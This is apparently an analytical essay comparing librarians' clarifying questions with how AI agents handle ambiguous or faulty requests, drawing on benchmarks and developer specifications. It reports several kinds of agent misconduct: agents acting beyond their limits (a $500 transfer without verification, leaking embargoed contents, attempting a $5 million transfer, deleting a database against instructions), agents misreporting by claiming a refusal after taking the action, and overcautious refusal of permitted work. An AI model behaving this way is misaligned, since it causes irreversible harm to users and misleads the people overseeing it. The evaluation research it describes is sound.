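People may also fail to notice the mistake. Before their main experiment on clarifying questions, Zheng and colleagues had 21 people each review three answers from an AI assistant. One answer broke a stated requirement, and six people noticed. Another contradicted its own source, and only one person noticed. A librarian told Taylor about chemists and engineers who received conflicting figures for a property, and guessed that about 1 percent of them evaluated the sources. The others took the first number, averaged them all, or chose the one that best fitted their own. A draft is therefore a good way to check the format, the subject or the level of detail, which the user can see, but a poor way to check a figure.

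An assistant can also show something too soon. In a study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), people chose between possible replies from a product recommendation system. They mostly preferred questions about the features they wanted while their needs were vague, and more often preferred to see particular items once their preferences were clearer. Taylor's librarians likewise asked some questions before making the trial search, since a patron learns very little from a sample chosen almost at random.

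If the user can easily correct a result, the agent may not need a separate draft. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, designed an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting, and counts what it would learn from the user's correction as part of the value of acting. When users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, the assistant often calculated that asking first had no advantage. The case for asking is stronger when an action ends the exchange, because the assistant can't learn from a correction. On simulated household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask about them, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. But an AI model played the users here too, and real people might make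 fewer of the corrections that the method relies on.

### Who clarifies in a chat, and when

Library chats include both kinds of clarification, before a search and in response to its results. The coding scheme that Radford and Connaway described in 2007 was part of a larger project whose full results appeared in 2011. The team drew a random sample of 850 chats from the roughly 650,000 held between July 2004 and October 2006 on QuestionPoint, a service shared by more than a thousand libraries worldwide. The sample included 258 chats with nothing to clarify, for instance because the user never asked a question or the connection failed.

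In the remaining 592 chats, librarians clarified the request in 436 (74 percent), and users volunteered a clarification in 136 (23 percent). A chat could include several kinds:

| What they clarified | Librarians (436 chats) | Users (136 chats) |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | 45% | 53% |
| The user's background, such as school grade or deadline | 31% | 26% |
| Searches already made | 20% | 14% |
| How much detail the user needed | 11% | 20% |
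| The type of source | 11% | 9% |
| Whether they had understood the other person | 20% | 15% |
| A misunderstanding by the other person | 2% | 15% |

Librarians made more than half of their clarifications before the search, while users clarified most often during it. The researchers suggest that some users had received a web page that didn't answer their question, or could see that the librarian was looking for the wrong thing. This would also explain why users corrected misunderstandings much more often than librarians did. For example, one librarian asked whether the user meant the John Stevens who was chief engineer of the Panama Canal, and the user replied that it was John Stevens III, the father of American railroads.

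When a result would take too long to produce, it is better to ask a question first. One user asked whether a 15-year-old could start "diving classes". The librarian searched for several minutes and reported that scuba lessons seem to start between the ages of 12 and 16. The user then explained that they meant driving. The answer exposed the typing error, but only after a long wait, and the user later logged off abruptly during another wait. The researchers suggest that the librarian could have asked, "Do you mean scuba diving or sky diving?" Neither option is right, but the question would probably have exposed the mistake in seconds.

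The team also checked the answers to 134 factual questions. Connaway and Radford cite the 98 correct answers as evidence that clarification improves accuracy. But librarians clarified most of the questions, so it is fairer to compare success rates with and without clarification. Librarians correctly answered 72 of the 96 questions they clarified (75 percent) and 26 of the 38 they didn't (68 percent). Excluding the five questions that needed no clarification lowers the second figure to 64 percent.

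A gap of 7 to 11 points could easily be due to chance with so few questions. It may also understate the benefit, since librarians tend to clarify the harder questions.

### The follow-up question

Librarians value the follow-up question, such as "Does this completely answer your question?", because it can reveal a misunderstanding the librarian didn't suspect. Before a search, the librarian has to guess which part of the request might be unclear. Afterwards, the patron can compare the answer with what they wanted.

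Follow-up questions were linked with correct answers in the Maryland surveys, and Kwon and Gregory found that they also strongly predicted how satisfied chat users were. In both cases, though, librarians may be more willing to ask when they have done well. Librarians in the QuestionPoint sample asked a follow-up question in 219 chats. This is half of the chats in which they clarified the request, but only 37 percent of all 592, close to the rate at Canadian reference desks.

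The patron also has to be able to judge the answer. If a librarian gives the wrong date for a battle and asks whether that answers the question, the patron will probably say yes. Asking works better when the patron can see the mistake, as with a book on the wrong kind of ulcer, and the librarian can then fetch another book.

An agent that emails a confidential report to the wrong client can't repair the mistake by asking afterward, "Is that what you wanted?" Before an irreversible action, it has to say what it is about to do and ask whether that's right. It might ask, "This report will go to everyone at Harper & Sons. Is that the right client?"

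Even when an agent can undo its work, waiting until afterwards to check with the user isn't always safe. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) concludes that an undo command alone doesn't justify letting an agent act without asking. The agent also needs a record of how things were before, permission to restore it, and a verified recovery method. The action must have had no irreversible effects elsewhere, and undoing it must not destroy later work. Suppose an agent rearranges a shared budget on Monday, colleagues add their figures on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the user says the new arrangement is wrong. Restoring the old version would erase the colleagues' figures. The user could have safely undone the change on Monday afternoon, so an agent that checks afterwards should do so promptly.

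A user's correction can also fix the agent's understanding without fixing what it has done. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), an agent can always discard a mistaken belief by going back to an earlier point in its record of the conversation, but it can only partly reverse its effects on the world. If an agent emails a report to the wrong client and the user corrects it, the agent will know where to send the next report, but the first will still be in the wrong client's inbox.

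### What an answer is worth later in the work

Users can also supply a missing fact while the agent is working. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, by Gulati and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers, measures how much supplying the fact helps at different stages. The researchers took 84 tasks with something missing from the instructions from three existing tests, which cover short jobs using software tools, office work at a simulated company, and repairs to real code. They ran more than 6,000 trials using four AI models, one of which did only the software tool tasks.

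Some agents had the full instructions from the start, and some never received the missing fact. The others received it in a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent as many actions as the same model usually took with full instructions. The agents could not ask for the fact, so the experiment measures the effect of timing separately from skill at asking.

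The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A goal is what the user wants the agent to produce, an input is where the data come from, and a constraint is a rule the work must follow.

| Missing fact | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
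| Input, tool tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, coding | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, coding | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, coding | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the tool tasks, supplying a missing goal 10 percent of the way through the work helped almost as much as supplying it at the start. Most of the benefit was gone by 30 percent, and all of it by 70. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet in CSV, a format spreadsheets open directly. Without more detail, the models produced JSON, which is meant mainly for programs. If the user mentioned CSV at 10 percent, the agent used it from the beginning. At 50 percent, two of three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90 percent, every model had finished the job in the wrong format.

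Each goal score for the tool tasks rests on only 18 combinations of task and model, so 0.78 is 14 successes and 0.50 is nine. Some of the early coding scores are higher than the scores with full instructions. The researchers attribute this to chance, or to the fact standing out more in a separate message than in a long instruction.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying a missing input stays useful through about half of the work, longer than supplying a missing goal, partly because agents can explore and find some inputs themselves. Their figures for the tool tasks give little support to this conclusion. Having the input from the start raised success by 24 points, from 0.33 to 0.57, but supplying it 10 percent of the way through raised success by 13 points, and supplying it at 30 or 50 percent by only 3. The coding tasks fit the claim better. Supplying an input halfway through added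 16 of a possible 20 points, compared with 21 of 37 for a goal.

The coding results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that supplying any type of fact after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never supplying it. Constraints supplied 90 percent of the way through a task raised success from 0.56 to 0.68, and late goals and inputs helped too. In the tool tasks, a late goal made almost no difference. A very late input lowered the score by 8 points, but with only 28 combinations this could be chance. The office tasks were too hard to test the claim, because agents succeeded at most 29 percent of the time even with full instructions. The study is good evidence that agents should ask early, but it doesn't show that they should avoid asking late.

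### A limit on what can be recovered

The researchers explain the decline with a bound:

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*),

where *C* is the share of the work already committed, meaning that it depended on the missing fact. Suppose a job takes 20 actions, and knowing the goal from the start would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points. If the agent has taken eight actions that depended on the goal, 40 percent of the job is committed, and learning the goal now can add at most 0.40 × 0.60, or 24 points.

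This example counts *C* as a share of the whole job. The paper defines it as a share of the actions taken so far, which gives strange results early on. If the first action depended on the goal, *C* would be 1, and under the bound the goal would be worthless with 19 actions left.

The bound also assumes that agents can't undo committed work, which is often false. In the coding tasks, supplying the goal 90 percent of the way through still added 25 of a possible 37 points. Under the bound, this could happen only if the agents had committed less than a third of their work by then. It seems more likely that they went back and rewrote their code.

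The assumption is true for irreversible actions, but the percentage of work completed is then a poor guide to when to ask. An agent clearing out a customer database might take 50 actions to read the records and one to delete them. Asking which customers to keep is nearly as useful after the fiftieth action as at the start, but almost useless after the deletion.

Waiting to ask wastes work even when every action can be undone. In the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that an agent with full instructions would not have taken was zero when the fact arrived a tenth of the way through, and rose to 22 percent when it arrived nine-tenths of the way through. Some of these actions were useful exploration, so the share wasted was probably lower.

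### Whether agents ask in time

In another 300 sessions on the office tasks, the agents could ask questions whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through the work and Claude 50 percent. In the tool tasks, supplying a missing goal had lost most of its value well before either point. The instructions warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, so they might have asked less without the warning.

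The abstract describes GPT-5.2's rate of asking questions as over-asking, which is odd because every task had something missing, although some of the gaps were harmless. GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude but completed only 3 percent of its sessions successfully, compared with Claude's 11 percent. The researchers suspect that Claude asked better questions, but acknowledge that other differences between the models could explain its higher success rate.

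Newer models have replaced all three, but more recent tests don't suggest that the problem has gone away. The *PersonaCUABench* experiment tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, so more than four in five runs had none. Only 24 percent of the questions were about something the user had left out.

Requiring an early question didn't help. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its average score on the simulated users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421. On tasks such as ordering food or sending an email, where the agent already had the complete original instruction, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. The simulated users answered the unnecessary questions by adding requirements that weren't part of the task.

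Missing constraints are especially easy to overlook because they don't stop the agent from finishing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 48 tasks with different kinds of information missing, using five models and four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and context. When the goal was missing, agents completed the task in 13.8 percent of runs. When a constraint was missing, they completed it in 77.5 percent of runs, about as often as with full instructions, but they followed the constraint in only 4.7 percent and never did both in the same run.

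A follow-up question might not reveal such a violation either. If an agent reads a confidential personnel file while preparing a staff schedule, the user may see only a good schedule.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how the agents that asked questions would have performed with complete answers, by replacing their results with those of the same model and harness given full instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when a goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when a constraint was missing, mainly because agents rarely asked. Averaged over all kinds of missing information, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three.

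The researchers recommend that harnesses let agents ask about an unresolved point before any action that depends on it. While the agent waits for an answer, it can continue with other work. If a user asks it to invite "the committee" to a meeting and there are two committees, the agent can immediately ask which one the user means, then write the invitation and look up both sets of addresses. It doesn't need the answer until it's ready to send the invitation.

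## How AI assistants now handle unclear requests

An agent's developer partly determines whether it stops to ask which committee its user means. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both cover guessing, asking and taking care before doing damage.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives an example similar to the instruction to clean up the project folder. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI treats this as a misunderstanding of the task. It tells its models to consider which of their actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes agents that fill in details users have left out while controlling side effects.

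The company revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models were taking more consequential actions and needed good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old. By this account, OpenAI now wants its models to

- follow both the wording and the spirit of an instruction, and consider other evidence of what the person wants,
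- cover every reading of an ambiguous question if possible,
- check with the person before doing something they might regret on reflection,
- ask for clarification as needed, or offer a safer alternative.

Responding to every possible meaning of an unclear request works well when the user wants information. A librarian who can't tell whether a patron said "whales" or "Wales" could bring a book on each. This approach doesn't work when an agent has to cancel one of two invoices and can't tell which, because cancelling both would be wrong whichever one the user meant.

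In the new Spec, OpenAI also addresses a problem that Taylor's librarians had. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases the user didn't foresee, but OpenAI also warns against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The librarian with an "eternal suspicion" of patrons' requests risked doing the same. OpenAI's solution is for the model to raise the issue and leave the decision to the user. For instance, if someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

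The Spec's protection against damage may be weaker now that users can explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects. This principle used to be at root level, the Spec's top tier, but is now at user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports a Claude model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A separate root-level rule still requires models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. Without it, an agent that wrongly believed it was in a test might delete a real database.

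Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers. They therefore do little to show a model or a reader what to do when the guidance conflicts, such as when a question would annoy the user but a wrong guess would waste an hour of their time.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on character and judgement than on rules. It tells Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the goals behind them. Anthropic acknowledges that when Claude works alone on a long task, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. Claude should therefore look for ways to ask someone a question while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic wants Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions, and thinks a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just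 before one. This is close to the rule for when to ask when *L* is large.

RUSA's guidelines give librarians a lower threshold for asking because they treat checking and following up as routine. The two companies let the model decide when a question is necessary. This suits an agent that takes hundreds of small steps in an afternoon, but a model that doesn't detect a problem won't ask about it. None of RUSA's six headings covers irreversible actions, presumably because a librarian who hands over the wrong book can usually fetch another.

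OpenAI supplements the model's judgement with other safeguards for "dots", agents that run all the time, each with its own computer. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (September 2026) lists custom rules that let users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. The separate check is useful because written guidance doesn't guarantee behaviour. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had instructions not to run destructive commands.

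### Pairs of nearly identical tasks

A test that includes only unclear requests can't distinguish a careful agent from one that always refuses. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote the tasks in *AgentAbstain* in pairs. In one version, everything the agent needs is present and consistent, and it should do the work. The other version has a single change, such as a missing name, an altered record or a missing tool, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chose at random could expect at most 25 percent.

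The researchers generated 263 pairs automatically, set in 42 simulated workplaces with a total of 541 tools. Three people each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94 to 98 percent of them well designed. In about half of the pairs, the agent had to change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. In the others, it had to produce a report or check a fact. When the task required a change, the agent passed only if a program confirmed that it had taken the critical action and an AI judge approved what it told the user.

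Seventeen models took the test once each:

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, are effectively tied, but they behave differently enough that a company choosing between them would notice. Gemini did more of the work it should have done, but it also acted more often when it shouldn't have. Claude was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

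In each row, the third percentage is almost exactly the product of the first two (for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.905 × 0.654 = 0.592), as expected if success on one half of a pair had no bearing on success on the other. The correlation within models was slightly negative, averaging −0.10. An agent that can rebook a flight is therefore no more likely to recognise when it shouldn't.

Librarians and agents may miss faulty requests for different reasons. In Halldorsson and Murfin's study, nobody corrected a general error without already knowing something about the subject, which suggests that knowledge helped them see that a request was wrong. Agents often already have the information they need. When a problem appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the agents' failures happened after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped them.

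That figure looks much more like another result from the same library study, in which professionals often recognised an error but did not try to correct it. The comparison isn't exact, because Halldorsson and Murfin used what staff said to judge that they had noticed the error, whereas an agent may have received the information without registering its importance. But in some cases the agent clearly had registered it. GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then reproduced the protected contents. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying payments was missing and transferred $500 anyway.

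### Which problems agents miss

Some kinds of problem were much harder for agents than others. The scores below are averages over the 17 models, calculated from each model's published results.

| Why the agent should hold back | Both versions correct |
|---|---|
| Its sources conflict | 28% |
| The instructions contradict each other | 33% |
| The action carries high stakes | 36% |
| The action is ambiguous | 39% |
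| A detail is missing | 51% |
| A new risk appears during the work | 55% |
| A tool fails | 56% |
| It lacks a suitable tool | 67% |

Agents are best at recognising when they can't do something. A missing or broken tool stops the work, but an agent with two conflicting records can pick one and carry on. When instructions contradicted each other, agents held back only 41 percent of the time, although they handled the versions without the contradiction correctly 90 percent of the time.

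The professional librarians in Halldorsson and Murfin's study dealt with indirect requests far better than with general errors. Both they and the agents had the most trouble when a request seemed complete but something in it was wrong. *AgentAbstain* has no indirect requests, though, so it can't show whether agents would match the librarians at uncovering a hidden need.

Liu and colleagues open with the example of a traveller who tells an agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Several leading models cancelled the flight, found no suitable alternative, and reported that the rebooking had failed, which left the traveller with no flight. The agent should have searched for the seat before cancelling. It didn't need to ask anything until the search showed that no window seat was available, when it could have asked whether the traveller would accept an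 aisle seat.

Agents held back about as often on tasks that called for a change as on those that called only for information, though they should have held back more often on changes if they were weighing the consequences of a mistake. They correctly held back in 58.5 percent of the first kind of task and 61.8 percent of the second. The AI judge classed 63 percent of all responses to the first kind as refusals, and 62 percent of those to the second. Seven of the 17 models refused less often when the task called for a change.

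This comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain different tasks, and creating a file is easy to undo. A wrong report can also do serious harm. But the high-stakes tasks show the same pattern. Three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money.

What agents told the user mattered too. In the versions where they should have held back, the results fell into four groups:

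- In 59.9 percent of runs, the agent took no critical action and told the user why, or asked for clarification.
- In 19.7 percent, it neither held back nor mentioned a problem.
- In 17.8 percent, it took no critical action but gave no clear refusal or question.
- In 2.6 percent, it was inconsistent, and usually took the action while telling the user that it had refused.

The third group did no damage, but a user who expected a finished job would find that the agent had neither done it nor asked a question. Two of the library students who emailed a university library had a similar experience when nobody replied. The fourth group is rare but dangerous because the user has no reason to repair anything. If an agent cancels a flight but reports that it declined to, the traveller won't know to book another. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made this kind of error in about one in ten of the runs where they should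 have left something unchanged.

*AgentAbstain* measures whether agents stop, and gives little information about how well they ask. An agent that lacks a detail passes whether it asks for the detail or says it can't do the task. The second response would count as a failure at a reference desk. The AI judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested, but its middling score of 48.7 percent gives no sign of favouritism.

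Other tests focus on the questions models ask. *Learning to Ask*, the 2024 study that sorted faulty instructions into four types, found that models tended to invent a missing detail instead of asking for it. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), which tests longer conversations, ten models asked too few questions. *HiL-Bench* (2026) covers tasks with incomplete specifications and penalises needless questions as well as missed ones. Without the penalty for needless questions, the test would favour an agent that asked about everything.

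The newest models in *AgentAbstain* were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later models haven't obviously solved the problem, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were among the agents that seldom asked anything in the *PersonaCUABench* experiment. Newer models aren't always more careful. From one generation to the next, Claude models improved by 13 percentage points at holding back and Gemini models by 22, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at holding back as they got better at acting.

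### Why training can discourage questions

Developers train models partly by scoring what they do, and many scoring methods count a question as a failure. Suppose an automatic test gives an agent 1 point for finishing a task correctly and nothing otherwise, and nobody answers its questions. An agent that guesses what the user wants and is right 30 percent of the time averages 0.3 points, while one that stops to ask always gets zero. Training on this test would favour guessing even if the guess were right only 5 percent of the time.

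Now suppose a simulated user replies, and four out of five replies make the request clear. If the agent succeeds in those cases and otherwise falls back on its guess, asking averages 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.86 points. Subtracting 0.05 for the user's trouble leaves 0.81. The agent's abilities are the same in both tests, but asking lowers its score in the first and raises it in the second.

A test also has to distinguish doing harm from doing nothing. Under the first scoring scheme, deleting the wrong files and leaving them alone both earn zero. If a wrong action instead loses a point, an agent that guesses right 30% of the time and wrong 70% of the time averages 0.30 − 0.70, or −0.40, so even stopping without an answer is better than guessing. According to Liu and colleagues, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) similarly argue that judging agents only by whether they complete tasks biases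 them toward compliance.

Human raters can create the same pressure. A rater who compares a complete answer with a clarifying question sees the answer as useful and the question as a delay, and may never learn that the answer was wrong for the person who asked. Deng and colleagues point out that developers mainly train language models to answer questions, and that the usual ratings reward fluent text more than questions that reduce uncertainty. They argue that models therefore ask safe, generic questions when they do ask. This pressure may not reflect what users prefer. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people were more satisfied with an assistant that asked two easy questions first.

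Deng and colleagues tested what happens when training rewards questions for the wrong reason. They trained versions of the small model that asks questions on behalf of a shopping or airline agent, and changed only the reward:

| What the training rewarded | Shopping tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions asked | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| An AI judge's opinion of the question | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
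| How probable the user's true goal seemed after the reply | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| How much the reply raised that probability | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The questions the judge rated highest helped with shopping tasks, which the model had been trained on, and seemed to do harm with airline tasks, which it hadn't. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the drop from 14.3 to 8.0 percent amounts to about three tasks, and the harm is less certain than it looks in the table. The third reward has a different flaw. If the user's goal is already obvious, its probability will be high after any reply, so the model is rewarded even for a pointless question. Subtracting the probability before the reply removes that reward, and the model trained this way asked about half as many questions.

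The simulated user can also spoil the training. If it reveals everything in reply to "Can you tell me more?", the model learns that vague questions work. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulated user that gave details only in reply to a specific, relevant question. But library patrons sometimes do explain everything when a librarian asks an open question, so a model trained this way might learn to avoid some questions that would work well with people.

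Rewarding models only for restraint would make them refuse requests they should carry out. Liu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which safety training made models refuse harmless requests. In *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the best at holding back but failed nearly a quarter of the tasks it should have carried out. The score alone doesn't show how many of those failures were refusals.

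### A method for deciding when to ask

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) distinguishes two reasons an agent can be unsure. "Find me a shirt" is hard because the user hasn't mentioned a colour or size, while a request for one exact shirt can be hard because the shop has hundreds of similar ones. A single confidence score may be equally low in both cases, but the agent should ask a question only in the first.

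Matsnev's method keeps the two apart. At each step, the agent

1. reads the request, what it can see, and the record of its earlier steps,
2. rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (only one correct reading) through 0.5 (at least one preference left open) to 1 (critical details missing), and explains the rating,
3. proposes an action and separately rates its confidence that the action will help,
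4. asks for clarification if the first rating is 0.5 or more, and otherwise takes the action,
5. adds both ratings and the explanations to its record.

The agent makes the first rating before choosing an action, so that it considers the request before settling on an interpretation. The whole step requires one call to the model and no training.

Matsnev tested this with five models on two simulated jobs, online shopping and household chores, with 100 tasks in each. Half the tasks were deliberately incomplete. Matsnev removed details such as "black" or "leather" from the shopping requests, and either the object or its destination from the chores, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, the program gave it the full one and the agent continued.

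The main score, called F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests, and recall is the share of incomplete requests that it asked about. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent gets a high F1 only if it asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. On average, the method scored about 0.28 higher than an agent with a single confidence rating, and 0.21 higher than one that also remembered its earlier ratings.

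Those comparisons make the method look stronger than it is. An agent that asked about every request would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.5, since half of the requests were incomplete. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

| Model | F1 for shopping | F1 for chores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.51 | 0.64 |
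| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On the shopping requests, only GLM-4.7 beat the agent that always asks. GPT-5.1 asked about roughly one in ten of the incomplete requests, and nearly three quarters of its questions were about complete ones. It did far better on the chores, where 94 percent of its questions were justified, although it still missed about half of the incomplete requests.

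The difference between the two jobs probably depends on how easy it is to notice that information is missing. "Put a mug somewhere" sounds odd, but a request for a shirt under a certain price sounds normal even after someone has deleted the colour. The student assistants in the Brigham Young test likewise asked fewer questions when people sounded as though they knew what they wanted.

Asking more accurately didn't help agents complete more tasks. Across all five of Matsnev's tests, including three with no deliberate gaps, agents with a single confidence rating completed 28.6 percent of tasks, and agents using the new method completed 27.0 percent. Matsnev read the runs that only the new method failed and found that the agent had often spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete and very little on what to do next. This is a plausible explanation for the lower completion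 rate, though the 1.6-point gap could be due to chance. Librarians also have less attention for the search while working out what to ask.

The method also depends on where the developer sets the threshold, and no single setting suited every model. With the chores, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's recall from 48 to 4 percent, so it almost stopped asking. The same change raised DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88, because its questions became more accurate and it still caught nearly every incomplete request. The two models evidently use the scale differently, so a developer who switched models without adjusting the threshold could turn a cautious agent into one that hardly ever asks, or the reverse.

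Confidence ratings can also seem more informative than they are. Matsnev multiplied together the ratings from each run, using a formula that also took account of the run's length, and tested whether the resulting score predicted whether the agent would fail. With the chores, it appeared to do so very well, but the predictions were about as good when Matsnev replaced GPT-5.1's ratings with random numbers. The score mostly reflected how long a run had lasted, and long runs fail more often.

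A more basic limitation is that the threshold, like any fixed confidence level, ignores the consequences of a mistake. An agent using it might permanently delete survey responses without asking, yet stop to ask about the colour of a shirt that the user could return. The procedure by Dong and colleagues does take the consequences into account.

A developer could combine the two approaches by lowering the threshold when an action is hard to undo. That would require the agent's ratings to behave like probabilities, but GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate on every test, by an average of between 24 and 66 percentage points. Matsnev didn't check the ratings of incomplete requests in the same way, but they come from the same model in the same reply. Matsnev concludes that developers should build uncertainty estimation into the model instead of asking for it in a prompt.
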